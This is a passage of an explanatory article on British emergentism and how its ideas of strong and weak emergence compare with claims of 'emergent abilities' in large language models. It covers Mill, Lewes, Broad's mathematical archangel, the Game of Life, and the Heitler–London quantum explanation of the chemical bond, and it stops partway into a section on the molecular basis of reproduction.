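# British Emergentism and Claims of Emergent Abilities in AI

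## What does it mean to call a property emergent?

Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts. A tornado consists of air, water and dust and cannot exist without them, yet a meteorologist can understand tornadoes without knowing any particle physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergent properties in general as dependent on the parts beneath them but also in some way autonomous from them. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what this autonomy consists of, which causes much of the confusion around the word.

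George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergent" into philosophy in 1875. He belonged to British emergentism, a tradition that ran from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) to C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Its members held that some properties of chemical compounds, organisms and minds follow laws that nobody could deduce from the laws of their parts. In 2022 a group of mostly Google researchers applied the word in a different sense to language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. Scientists who study complex systems use the word in a third sense.

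In all three usages, a property does not count as emergent merely because a whole has it and its parts lack it. Chalmers's *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of properties like that. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* calls this "nominal" emergence and gives the example of a circle. No single point has a shape, but anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can work out that they form a circle. Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that the ability to recognise cats belongs to a whole neural network and not to any one of its artificial neurons. That is true, but by itself it shows only that the ability is nominally emergent.

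### Strong emergence

For Chalmers, a high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. The 2006 version of his definition also requires the phenomenon to arise from the lower level. The words "in principle" exclude truths that are merely hard to deduce. Chalmers thinks a being with unlimited powers of calculation and a complete catalogue of the physical facts could deduce the facts of chemistry and biology, but not what it feels like to see red. He considers consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence, though many philosophers dispute this.

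A strongly emergent property can still depend on its base. Chalmers thinks that an exact duplicate of a person's brain would have the same experiences as the original. He attributes this to additional basic laws that connect brains to experience and are not part of physics. Broad's "trans-ordinal laws", which link a property of a whole to its parts and structure, are similar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead calls emergence weak if it is compatible with physicalism and strong if it is not. Physicalism is the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine everything in nature. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, makes the same distinction and argues that these are the only two kinds of emergence.

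The two tests usually give the same result. If the physical facts guarantee a high-level fact, as the positions of the points guarantee the circle, then no extra law is needed to connect them, and an ideal reasoner should be able to deduce the high-level fact from the physical ones. If the connection depends on a further law of nature that could have been otherwise, the physical facts alone don't guarantee the high-level fact. The reasoner then needs that law as an extra premise, and physicalism is false.

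But deducibility concerns what a reasoner could know, while physicalism concerns what exists, so the verdicts can differ. Some physicalists accept that no one could deduce experience from a description of the brain, but still insist that experience is nothing more than brain activity. They would accept Chalmers's premise but deny that it reveals anything non-physical. Deducibility is the easier test to apply to a computer program, because engineers can inspect every part.

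### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

A weakly emergent property is fully determined by a system's parts and their rules but is not obvious from them. Chalmers defines it as a property unexpected given the low-level principles. On this definition, weak emergence depends partly on the observer, since what surprises a beginner may not surprise an expert.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) sought a definition of emergence that doesn't depend on an observer. If a system's parts change according to a rule, a large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent when it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions (in the simplest case, just the starting state) "but only by simulation". To simulate is to apply the rule to every part, then apply it again to the result, and so on until the property appears or fails to appear. A property is not weakly emergent if it can be derived by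 a short-cut, such as a formula that gives the state at step one million without the steps in between. A perfect calculator would simulate faster than people do but would still have to simulate, so the definition doesn't depend on human limitations.

The standard illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each of which is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Only two rules apply at every step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and otherwise dies, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

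Here is a pattern of five living cells, called a glider, over four steps:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have only one living neighbour, so they die. The other three have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one just below the middle of the bottom three, have exactly three living neighbours and come alive. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell further down and one cell to the right. The glider will cross an empty grid this way forever, although no cell moves and the rules contain nothing about gliders or motion.

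Chalmers offers gliders as a clear case of weak emergence without strong emergence, because they follow from the rules even though few people would guess at them. A lone glider does not meet Bedau's stricter definition, because its position can be predicted without simulation. Anyone who has worked through its four-step cycle can calculate that after four million steps it will be a million cells along the diagonal.

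One of Bedau's examples of an emergent property in the Game of Life is whether a typical starting pattern will soon produce a glider. Another involves the R pentomino, a different arrangement of five cells, which keeps changing and throwing off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable state. The only known way to find this out is to run the pattern. Conway proved that patterns in the game can act as a universal computer, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

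Suppose instead that a dead cell comes alive whenever any neighbour is alive, and that living cells never die. A single living cell then grows into a square that is 2*t* + 1 cells wide after *t* steps. Because this formula gives the width without simulating each step, the width is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition.

In *Two Concepts of Emergence*, O'Connor uses variations on the game as toy worlds for thinking about both kinds of emergence. Strong emergence in such a world would require a different kind of law, for example an additional one that applies only where a glider has formed. Someone who knew the ordinary rule perfectly, and had tested it on every other pattern, would then predict the wrong next step for the glider.

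*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) reports that scientists almost always use "emergence" to mean weak emergence.

### What a language model is

The third sense of "emergent" comes from research on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks into which the program divides text. The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths, that determine what it does with its input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Almost all current language models use a network design called the transformer, which lets the model draw on the most relevant earlier tokens.

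An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the model's parameters. They start out random, and in pretraining the developers run the model over a vast quantity of text while the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to make the actual next token a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a "base model", which developers then refine in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

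Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). By this rule, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as GPT-3's. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,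 Risks, and Safeguards*.

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A typical one has the form

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *E*, *A* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If *b* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the rest of the loss by about 11 per cent. Laws like this have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is why developers can estimate the loss of a large model before they build it.

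Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, to find out whether a model can do things like add three-digit numbers or answer a question about contract law. A low loss does not show this directly. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing scores 25 per cent, and researchers judge a model against this "chance" level. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that many benchmarks are out of date and that developers have sometimes trained models on the test questions.

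### Abrupt abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. They adapted this definition from the more general idea that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", which they trace to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. On a graph of benchmark score against training compute, the score stays near chance until compute passes some threshold, then abruptly climbs well above chance. They infer that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

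Wei and colleagues define emergence by comparing one whole with another, a small model with a large one, whereas strong and weak emergence relate a whole to its own parts. Their definition does not mention parts. The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on how developers build the models, and Wei and colleagues accept that better training data might lower it.

The usage has spread, and *Emergence* (2025) counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that emergence in complexity science carries "no requirement for discontinuity". Engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking a single molecule. For Krakauer and colleagues, the fluid's properties are emergent because this compressed description is available, however gradually the properties appear. They would reserve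 the word for language models that form new compressed representations inside the network and perform well because of them. The objection is partly about which field gets to define the word, but it is also substantive, because a sudden rise on a graph is not evidence of any particular organisation inside the model.

### Why the senses are independent

An ability can appear abruptly and still have a complete explanation. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Models with enough layers can learn to solve it. The jump is real, but nothing about it suggests strong emergence, because anyone who knows how many layers a model has can say in advance whether it must fail.

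Conversely, a smooth change does not rule out strong emergence. As a thought experiment, suppose Chalmers is right that basic laws connect brains to experience, and suppose that under one of these laws the intensity of an experience rises steadily with some measurable quantity in the brain. A graph of intensity against that quantity would have no jump, but the experience would still not be deducible from the physical facts.

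Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on what one plots, whereas deducibility does not. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined more than a hundred pretraining runs and broke the loss down token by token. The models learned individual tokens in their contexts in separate, localised events, which added up to the familiar smooth loss curve.

Each sense therefore calls for its own kind of evidence.

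| Sense | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The whole behaves in a way that complete knowledge of its parts and their arrangement leaves open, such as a force or law that operates only in wholes of that kind | A derivation of the property from the parts, including one by simulation |
| Weak (Bedau) | The property follows when one runs the system, and there is a proof or good reason to think that no short-cut exists | A short-cut derivation, or a failure to derive the property even by simulation |
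| Abrupt | Models across a range of smaller sizes score near chance, and larger ones score well above it | Models of intermediate size score in between, or another reasonable way of scoring gives a steady rise |

Strong emergence is the hardest kind to establish, because the lack of an explanation is not enough to show it. Bedau allows that consciousness might be strongly emergent, since it still resists explanation in terms of smaller parts, but he adds that this resistance might only reflect our ignorance. Similarly, he says that if someone found a short-cut for a property that scientists had always had to simulate, the discovery would show that the property had never been weakly emergent.

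## What did the British emergentists claim about chemistry, life and mind?

The British emergentists wanted to know why a physicist can calculate the path of a cannonball before it is fired, while a chemist of their time had to mix two substances to find out what they would produce. They answered that new laws take effect when parts combine in certain ways, and that people can discover these laws only by observing such combinations. They disagreed about whether observation would always be necessary. The two earliest, Mill and Lewes, hoped that chemists would one day predict new compounds.

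### Mill's two ways of combining causes

Mill's "Of the Composition of Causes", a chapter of *A System of Logic*, starts with mechanics. If one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Each force has its full effect, so anyone who knows what each does alone can work out what they do together. Mill calls this the composition of causes. It also covers causes that cancel out. When a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, but the stream and the drain each still have their full effect.

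Chemical combination is different. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Mill concludes that when substances combine, most of the laws they obey separately stop applying, and other laws, which he calls "heteropathic", replace them. In his view, this is why mechanics is a deductive science and chemistry is not.

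Mill thinks this is even more true of living things. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, but nobody could predict from their properties that a tongue can taste, unless gelatine or fibrin could taste too. His reason is that the conclusion of an argument cannot contain an elementary fact that was missing from its premises. Tasting is an experience, so this example differs in kind from water, but Mill treats the two together. Broad later separated them.

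Mill thinks that causes usually add up and that heteropathic laws are the exceptions. A compound weighs exactly as much as its elements, and the materials of a living body still obey mechanical and chemical laws except where the new laws counteract them. The new laws can also combine additively with one another. Mill therefore thinks that nobody will ever deduce the laws of life from the laws of the ingredients, but that biologists may be able to deduce the very complicated facts about living things from a few fairly simple laws of life.

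Summaries of Mill often leave out what he says next about chemistry. In the text of the 1859 edition, he expects that it will probably become a deductive science. The properties of a compound will never be the sum of the properties of its elements, but there may be "some constant relation" between them. If chemists discovered it, they could foresee what a new combination would produce before trying it. He thinks they have already made a start:

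- John Dalton's law of definite proportions settles the quantities in which elements combine.
- Claude Berthollet found that two dissolved salts exchange their components whenever the exchange would produce a less soluble compound.
- Chemists can list many properties that the compounds of any acid with any base will share.

Mill denies that a compound's properties are the sum of its components' properties, but he does not rule out that chemists could deduce them. To do so, they would need extra premises, which he describes as laws about how some laws generate others.

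Mill's chapter also contains an example that resembles the abrupt abilities of language models. In it, a certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. The heat increases steadily, but its effects differ in kind, so no ratio can relate them. Mill uses this against the supposed axiom that effects are proportional to their causes. The important point for him is that the body has become subject to new laws, which a sudden change alone would not prove.

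### Lewes, Alexander and Lloyd Morgan

Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), contrasts emergents with resultants. A resultant is a sum or difference of its components, and an observer can trace each component's contribution to it. A planet's path, for example, is a resultant of its forward motion and its motion towards the sun. An emergent has components of unlike kinds, and nobody can trace how they produced it. For example, gold stays unchanged in hydrochloric acid or nitric acid alone but turns into a chloride in a mixture of the two, which no one could have foreseen.

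Whether Lewes counts an effect as emergent depends heavily on what people know. He says that scientists may some day express the formation of water in a mathematical formula, and that "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". He adds that, strictly speaking, every real effect is an emergent, because nobody knows all the factors with complete accuracy. His position is much weaker than the claim that an effect can't be deduced even in principle.

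The philosopher Samuel Alexander made emergence part of a theory of the whole universe in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920). He thought everything develops out of space-time through a series of levels, which include matter, life and mind. At each level, a sufficiently complex arrangement of things from the level below has a new quality. In *The Order of Empirical Qualities*, Alexander says that such qualities cannot be explained and that investigators should accept them with "natural piety". He imagines a calculator who knows the state of the universe and the law by which it changes. The calculator could work out where everything will be at any later time, but could not predict which qualities would appear "unless he lived to observe them".

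Yet Alexander also holds that a living process is a physical and chemical process, which scientists could describe completely in physical and chemical terms if they knew the arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests that his view may be close to what philosophers now call weak emergence.

The biologist and psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan popularised the idea in *Emergent Evolution* (1923). His first lecture, *Emergence*, uses carbon bisulphide, a compound of carbon and sulphur, to show that one substance can have both resultant and emergent properties. A chemist could calculate its weight, a resultant, before anyone had made the compound, but chemists had to make it to discover some of its other properties, which are emergents.

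Lloyd Morgan also claims that the higher level affects the lower one. When life is present, he says, physical events run a different course than they would without it. He adds that physics and chemistry cannot adequately account for what happens in an organism, so his claim goes beyond the undisputed point that matter arranged as a living body moves differently from matter arranged in other ways. If he is right, a scientist who applied only the laws of non-living matter to an organism would sometimes predict the wrong thing.

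### Broad's definition

Broad (1925), in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, gave the most careful statement of the view. The book grew out of lectures that he gave at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1923. He considers a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R, which he writes as R(A, B, C). The emergent theory makes three claims about some wholes of this form:

- All wholes with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation have certain characteristic properties.
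- The parts can also occur in wholes where they stand in a different kind of relation.
- Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

Someone who holds what Broad calls a mechanistic theory accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

The words about other wholes matter because knowledge of the parts in isolation is never enough, even for simple machines. If one tap alone delivers ten litres a minute and another delivers five, it does not follow logically that they will deliver fifteen together. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly when both are open, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the volume will change as the water mixes. Predicting the total also requires a law of composition, a rule for how the separate effects combine. People learn such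 laws by observing other combinations, and Broad thinks they often forget they are relying on them.

In mechanics, one simple law of composition works for wholes of very different kinds. Broad's chapter *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* gives a nearly perfect example, particles that attract one another by gravity. A single law gives the pull between any two of them, and the total pull on each is the vector sum of the separate pulls. Similarly, someone who had never seen a clock could predict its behavior from a description of its springs and wheels, together with rules learned from other objects.

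Broad knew of no such law in chemistry. To learn the properties of silver chloride, chemists had to examine silver chloride itself, because studying silver and chlorine separately, or all the other compounds of each, would not have helped. As far as anyone knew, the law connecting silver chloride's properties with its elements and structure was "unique and ultimate", meaning that it was not an instance of a general law about compounds and could not be obtained by combining a law about silver compounds with one about chlorine compounds. Broad accepted that chemists had found some more limited regularities, such as the link between a certain group of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms and acidity, but they had found these by comparing actual compounds.

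By this standard, silver chloride would no longer be emergent if Mill's hope came true, because chemists could then deduce its properties from a general law learned from other compounds. They might still have to study compounds of some kind to learn that law.

Broad says that the properties of silver chloride are "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine. Whenever the two elements combine in the right proportions and structure, the same properties appear, and nothing else has them. But he denies that anyone could deduce these properties from those of the elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he uses a test of what people could know to identify what he takes to be a feature of the world. Such a test might seem to reveal only the limits of human knowledge, so Broad asks what a reasoner without those limits could deduce.

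### The mathematical archangel

Broad's thought experiment proceeds in six steps.

1. Suppose that the atoms of all elements consist of positively and negatively charged particles, and differ only in how many they contain and how these are arranged. Broad considered this very probable.
2. Suppose also that all the particles obey the same elementary laws, and that their effects combine according to a single law, however complicated the whole. This is the mechanistic theory of chemistry.
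3. It would then be possible in theory to deduce how an element behaves from the structure of its atoms, without ever observing a sample. One could work out which other elements it combines with, in what proportions, and how the compounds react.
4. There are two obstacles in practice. The mathematics might be too difficult, and people cannot see atoms, so they have to infer the structure of an atom from the behaviour of visible samples.
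5. Remove both obstacles by imagining a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and can see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks.
6. If the mechanistic theory is true, the archangel can deduce the properties of silver chloride without having observed any. If the emergent theory is true, he cannot predict them any better than a human chemist can.

Broad regards whether chemistry is emergent as a question for scientists. He describes emergence in chemistry as a possible view with a good deal in its favour, but his argument does not establish it, and he does not claim that it does. Both sides could accept that no chemist in 1925 could deduce the properties of silver chloride from the structure of atoms. The archangel example shows that they disagree about whether better mathematics and better eyesight would be enough. For Lewes, water would stop being an emergent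 as soon as someone found the formula, but on Broad's definition the discovery would show that water had never been emergent.

### The smell of ammonia

Broad then uses the archangel a second time, and this time he reaches a firm conclusion. He assumes for the sake of argument that the mechanistic theory of chemistry is true, and considers a textbook description of ammonia. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them. The resulting gas has three atoms of hydrogen for every atom of nitrogen, dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell.

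The archangel could deduce everything in this statement except the smell. He would know the exact structure of ammonia and could predict how it would change the lining of the nose and the nerves connected to it. But he could not know that these changes would come with any smell, let alone the particular smell of ammonia, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

Broad gives a reason for this when he discusses colour. People can form the idea of a motion that nobody has ever seen by specifying its direction and speed. But they could not form the idea of blue without having seen something blue, however long they thought about colour in general or about red and green. So even someone who knew that colours depend on vibrations could not work out which colour would go with a new kind of vibration.

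Broad calls the laws that connect particles with colours, smells and temperatures "trans-physical", and he considers it certain that they are emergent. His argument is strong because he grants the mechanist everything about chemistry. Its weak point is that he infers what kinds of law exist from what the archangel can conceive. The physicalists described earlier agree that nobody could deduce experience from a description of the brain, but they would say that this is because the archangel lacks a concept, and that no extra law of nature is needed.

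Broad is much less certain about behaviour that involves only the movement and arrangement of matter, such as breathing. Perhaps nobody could deduce the details of breathing from any amount of knowledge about non-living things, which would make it emergent. But breathing is a movement, and people can predict the movements of some complicated things, such as clocks, from their structure. He therefore concedes that no one can prove that breathing is emergent. Any law within the physical world might look emergent only because of "our imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure" or because our mathematics is not good enough.

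This concession also applies to the chemical behaviour of silver chloride. A successful deduction could therefore refute Broad's view of chemistry, and quantum physicists soon began to explain chemical bonds. Such a deduction would not affect his argument about ammonia, because he had already assumed that one was possible.

### Orders and their laws

Broad says that if emergence is real, the world forms a hierarchy of "orders". Each order consists of wholes whose parts belong to the order below, as living bodies consist of chemical compounds. An intra-ordinal law connects properties of things within one order. A trans-ordinal law connects adjacent orders by linking the parts of a whole and their arrangement to properties of the whole that nobody could have deduced from the laws of lower orders.

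Even then, some properties of a living body would not be emergent. Broad divides the properties of a whole into three classes and gives possible examples of each.

| Class of property | What defines it | Possible example in living bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate characteristic | All wholes of this order have it and none of a lower order do, and nobody could deduce it from the parts, the structure and the laws of lower orders | The power to reproduce |
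| Reducible characteristic | It is characteristic of this order, but one could in theory deduce it from the parts, the structure and the laws of lower orders | Many facts about how the heart beats |
| Ordinally neutral property | Wholes of this order share it with wholes of lower orders | Mass |

The trans-physical laws about colour and smell are always emergent, but an emergent law does not have to be trans-physical. For example, a trans-ordinal law about breathing would concern only movements.

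Broad sees nothing mysterious or unscientific in a trans-ordinal law. Once scientists have discovered one, they can use it like any other law to make predictions, suggest experiments and control things. The only difference is that they cannot discover it until they meet a whole of the higher order, so a new kind of whole may surprise them the first time they meet one but should not after that.

He admits that mechanism offers a more unified picture, in which there is really only one science. He calls this "a magnificent ideal" and says it has led scientists to many connections they would otherwise have missed. But he denies that science depends on it. Chemistry had become a large and reliable science long before anyone thought of the electron, and even chemists who accepted the electron theory could hardly use it in their work.

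### Life without an added ingredient

Emergentism is easily confused with the kind of vitalism that explains life by an extra ingredient. That view's best-known defender, the German biologist Hans Driesch, knew that a single cell separated from a very early embryo can sometimes grow into a complete animal. He thought no machine could do this, and concluded that a non-material agent, which he called an entelechy, directs the growth of living things.

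Broad calls this Substantial Vitalism and rejects it. Chemists had sometimes explained a compound's behaviour by an element they had not yet isolated, but they had isolated many other elements, whereas nobody had ever isolated an entelechy. Chemists could also move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change, but nobody could move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse and see the corpse begin to behave like a living body. Broad adds that Driesch's experiments do not even rule out mechanism, since a tiny fragment of an embryo may still contain a vast number of similar and very complex microscopic structures.

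Alexander and Lloyd Morgan also rejected vitalism. Alexander thought it more reasonable to say that matter arranged as it is in living things has new powers than to invent an entity to explain those powers. Lloyd Morgan asked why anyone who believes in vitalism should not also believe in "crystalism" and "moleculism".

Broad's own position, Emergent Vitalism, is that a living body contains only chemical compounds, and that their nature and arrangement completely determine how it behaves, but that people can discover the laws of that behaviour only by studying living bodies. He prefers this "on the whole" to the mechanistic theory of life, and his main reason concerns the origin of organisms. Organisms look as though someone designed them to survive and reproduce. The only things that look designed and are certainly mechanical are artificial machines, which always have a designer. He argues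 that anyone who believes organisms are machines should therefore believe that a god designed the first ones. An emergentist can say instead that matter has a natural tendency to form wholes of higher and higher orders.

This is one of his weaker arguments. He does not discuss natural selection, which can make organisms look designed without a designer, though it can begin only once something reproduces. He also admits that the natural tendency he proposes is vague and that scientists would have to work out the details.

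### Mind

Alexander and Broad both thought that mind was emergent, but they described its relation to the brain differently. In *The Clue to Quality*, another chapter of *Space, Time, and Deity*, Alexander says that a mental process and the corresponding brain process are a single process. The person experiences it as thought or feeling, and an observer would see it as nerve activity. He rejects the idea that consciousness is a by-product with no effects, because he sees no evidence that the same brain process could occur without it. But he insists that no amount of physiological knowledge would have let anyone predict that the process would be conscious.

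Broad reaches his view by elimination. He lists seventeen possible theories of how mind relates to matter and rejects ten. One of the ten is behaviourism, the theory that having a mind is nothing more than behaving in certain ways. He objects that one can ask whether a movement of molecules is fast or slow, or straight or circular, but it is nonsense to ask this about someone's awareness of a red patch. He concludes that being an awareness of red and being a movement of molecules are two different characteristics, though he allows that a single event in the brain might have both.

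Emergent Materialism, one of the seven remaining theories, says that matter is basic and that mind is an emergent characteristic of certain material things. Broad notes that only living organisms show signs of mind, and that more complex organisms show higher mental abilities. He thinks this strongly suggests that at least the higher abilities are either emergent or reducible, and he sees no prospect of reducing them.

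Broad applies the same reasoning within the mind. Suppose that seeing a pink rat consists entirely of feelings and sensations in a certain arrangement. Someone who knew all the laws of feelings and sensations, but had never come across a perception, could not deduce that this arrangement would be a perception of anything, let alone of a pink rat. He concludes that being a perception is at best an emergent characteristic, like the behaviour of silver chloride.

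## Why did British emergentism decline?

No British emergentist after Broad wrote a book as important as *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. By the 1930s the view was losing support, and for several decades few philosophers wanted to be associated with it. Historians disagree about why. Whether the emergentists were wrong about chemistry and life is a separate question, because people can give up a false view for bad reasons.

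### McLaughlin's account

The most influential answer is that science refuted the emergentists. McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, argues that their view was a reasonable guess about how the world works and contained no philosophical mistake, but that later discoveries provided evidence against it.

McLaughlin restates the guess in terms of forces. In classical physics, gravity and the electric force act between pairs of particles, and the total force on a particle is the sum of these forces. A "configurational force" would be a fundamental force that only certain arrangements of particles exert. If silver and chlorine atoms attracted each other through such a force, someone who knew all the pairwise forces would predict the wrong movements. Van der Waals forces, which are weak attractions between molecules, are not configurational. Two elementary particles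 cannot exert them, but they result from ordinary electrical forces and so are not fundamental.

Newton's laws of motion allow configurational forces, since they describe how bodies respond to forces without listing which forces exist. McLaughlin thinks the same is true of Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics. To apply the equation, a physicist must first supply the Hamiltonian, an expression for the system's energies. Those energies could in principle have included a special chemical energy.

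For a long time the evidence was also compatible with such forces. In 1909 the chemist Walter Nernst reviewed forty years of research and concluded that nobody had explained chemical bonds. He thought it reasonably certain that there were non-electrical forces "somewhat of the nature of Newtonian gravity". In June 1922 the physicist Niels Bohr, lecturing in Göttingen, used the outermost electrons of atoms to explain the pattern of the periodic table. When Broad lectured in Cambridge the following year, he still treated the mechanistic theory of chemistry as an open possibility.

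Quantum mechanics arrived just after Broad's book came out. McLaughlin argues that quantum explanations of bonding, and the advances in molecular biology they made possible, left "not a scintilla of evidence" for configurational forces in chemistry or biology. He does not say they made such forces logically impossible. He leaves consciousness out of his argument, so the argument does not affect Broad's claim about the smell of ammonia.

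### How quantum mechanics explains a chemical bond

A hydrogen molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms, each with one proton and one electron. Both atoms are electrically neutral, so it is not obvious why they bond so strongly. In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained the bond by using Schrödinger's equation to calculate its strength, as the historian Gavroglu recounts.

The Schrödinger equation describes electrons by a wavefunction, which assigns a number to each of their possible arrangements. The square of the number's size gives the probability of finding the electrons in that arrangement. The Hamiltonian for a molecule has terms for the kinetic energy of each particle, the attraction between electrons and nuclei, the repulsion between electrons and the repulsion between nuclei, but no term for chemical affinity.

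Heitler and London's method works as follows.

1. Hold the two nuclei, A and B, at a fixed distance from each other. Let *a* be the wavefunction of an electron in an isolated atom at A, and *b* the same for B. If electron 1 is at A and electron 2 is at B, their joint wavefunction is *a*(1)*b*(2).
2. Electrons are identical, so *a*(2)*b*(1), with the electrons exchanged, is an equally good description. Combine the two descriptions, either by adding them or by subtracting one from the other.
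3. Calculate the energy of each combination. The result is

   *E*± = 2*E*ₕ + (*J* ± *K*) / (1 ± *S*²)

   where the plus signs go with addition and the minus signs with subtraction. *E*ₕ is the energy of a single hydrogen atom, and *J* is the ordinary electrical energy between the two atoms. *K* is the exchange energy, which appears only because both descriptions contribute. *S* measures how much *a* and *b* overlap.
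4. Repeat the calculation for other distances. At moderate distances *K* is large and negative, so the sum has less energy than two separate atoms, and the atoms attract. The difference has more energy, and the atoms repel.
5. Find the distance at which the sum has the least energy. This is the predicted length of the bond. The gap between that energy and the energy of two separate atoms is the binding energy, which is what it takes to pull the molecule apart.

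In the sum, the electrons spend more time between the nuclei than they would in two separate atoms. *Impact of the Heitler–London hydrogen molecule paper on chemistry*, a review for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, attributes the bond to this extra negative charge, which attracts both nuclei.

The calculation also explains why an atom can form only a limited number of bonds. Electrons have a property called spin, which can point in one of two directions. Pauli's exclusion principle implies that two electrons can share the bonding state only if their spins are opposite. Once two hydrogen atoms have paired their electrons, a third atom cannot join in the same way. Helium atoms do not form such bonds with one another because each atom's two electrons are already paired.

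According to Weinbaum (1933), Heitler and London had only an estimate for one of the quantities they needed, which Yoshikatsu Sugiura soon calculated. Weinbaum improved the wavefunction by allowing both electrons to be on the same atom some of the time and by letting each atom distort the other. In the same year, Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used a more flexible wavefunction that included the distance between the electrons. The table gives binding energies in electronvolts (eV).

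| Calculation | Binding energy |
|---|---|
| Electron 1 always at A and electron 2 always at B | about 0.25 eV |
| Heitler and London, with Sugiura's value | about 3.1 eV |
| Weinbaum | 4.10 eV |
| James and Coolidge | about 4.7 eV |
| Measured | about 4.7 eV |

The first realistic calculation, in 1927, gave about two thirds of the measured bond energy. By 1933, James and Coolidge had closed the gap by solving the same equation more accurately, without adding a force. This improvement is stronger evidence against a special chemical force than the 1927 result alone, because if such a force had contributed much to the bond, better mathematics would have left part of the energy unexplained.

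This is close to what Broad's mathematical archangel would have to do. Physicists had learned the law of electrical attraction and the exclusion principle by studying other things, including the light that atoms emit. They could then calculate the strength of the bond in hydrogen without any measurements of hydrogen molecules. The bond is therefore not emergent by Broad's definition. A hydrogen molecule is much simpler than silver chloride, but the same kinds of energy appear in the Hamiltonian for both.

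McLaughlin adds that the mechanists were not entirely right either. Most of the binding energy disappears if one treats each electron as belonging to its own atom, as the first row of the table shows. Broad was right to doubt that anyone could explain chemical bonds by adding up the properties of individual electrons. But the exclusion principle applies to electrons everywhere, whereas an emergentist needs a law that holds only for a particular compound or type of compound.

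### The molecular basis of reproduction

Broad's example of a property of living bodies that might be emergent was the power to reproduce. Biologists could prove him wrong without reducing chemistry to physics, because Broad says that a mechanist about life only has to hold that an organism's behaviour follows from its structure, its chemical compounds and the properties these compounds show outside living things.

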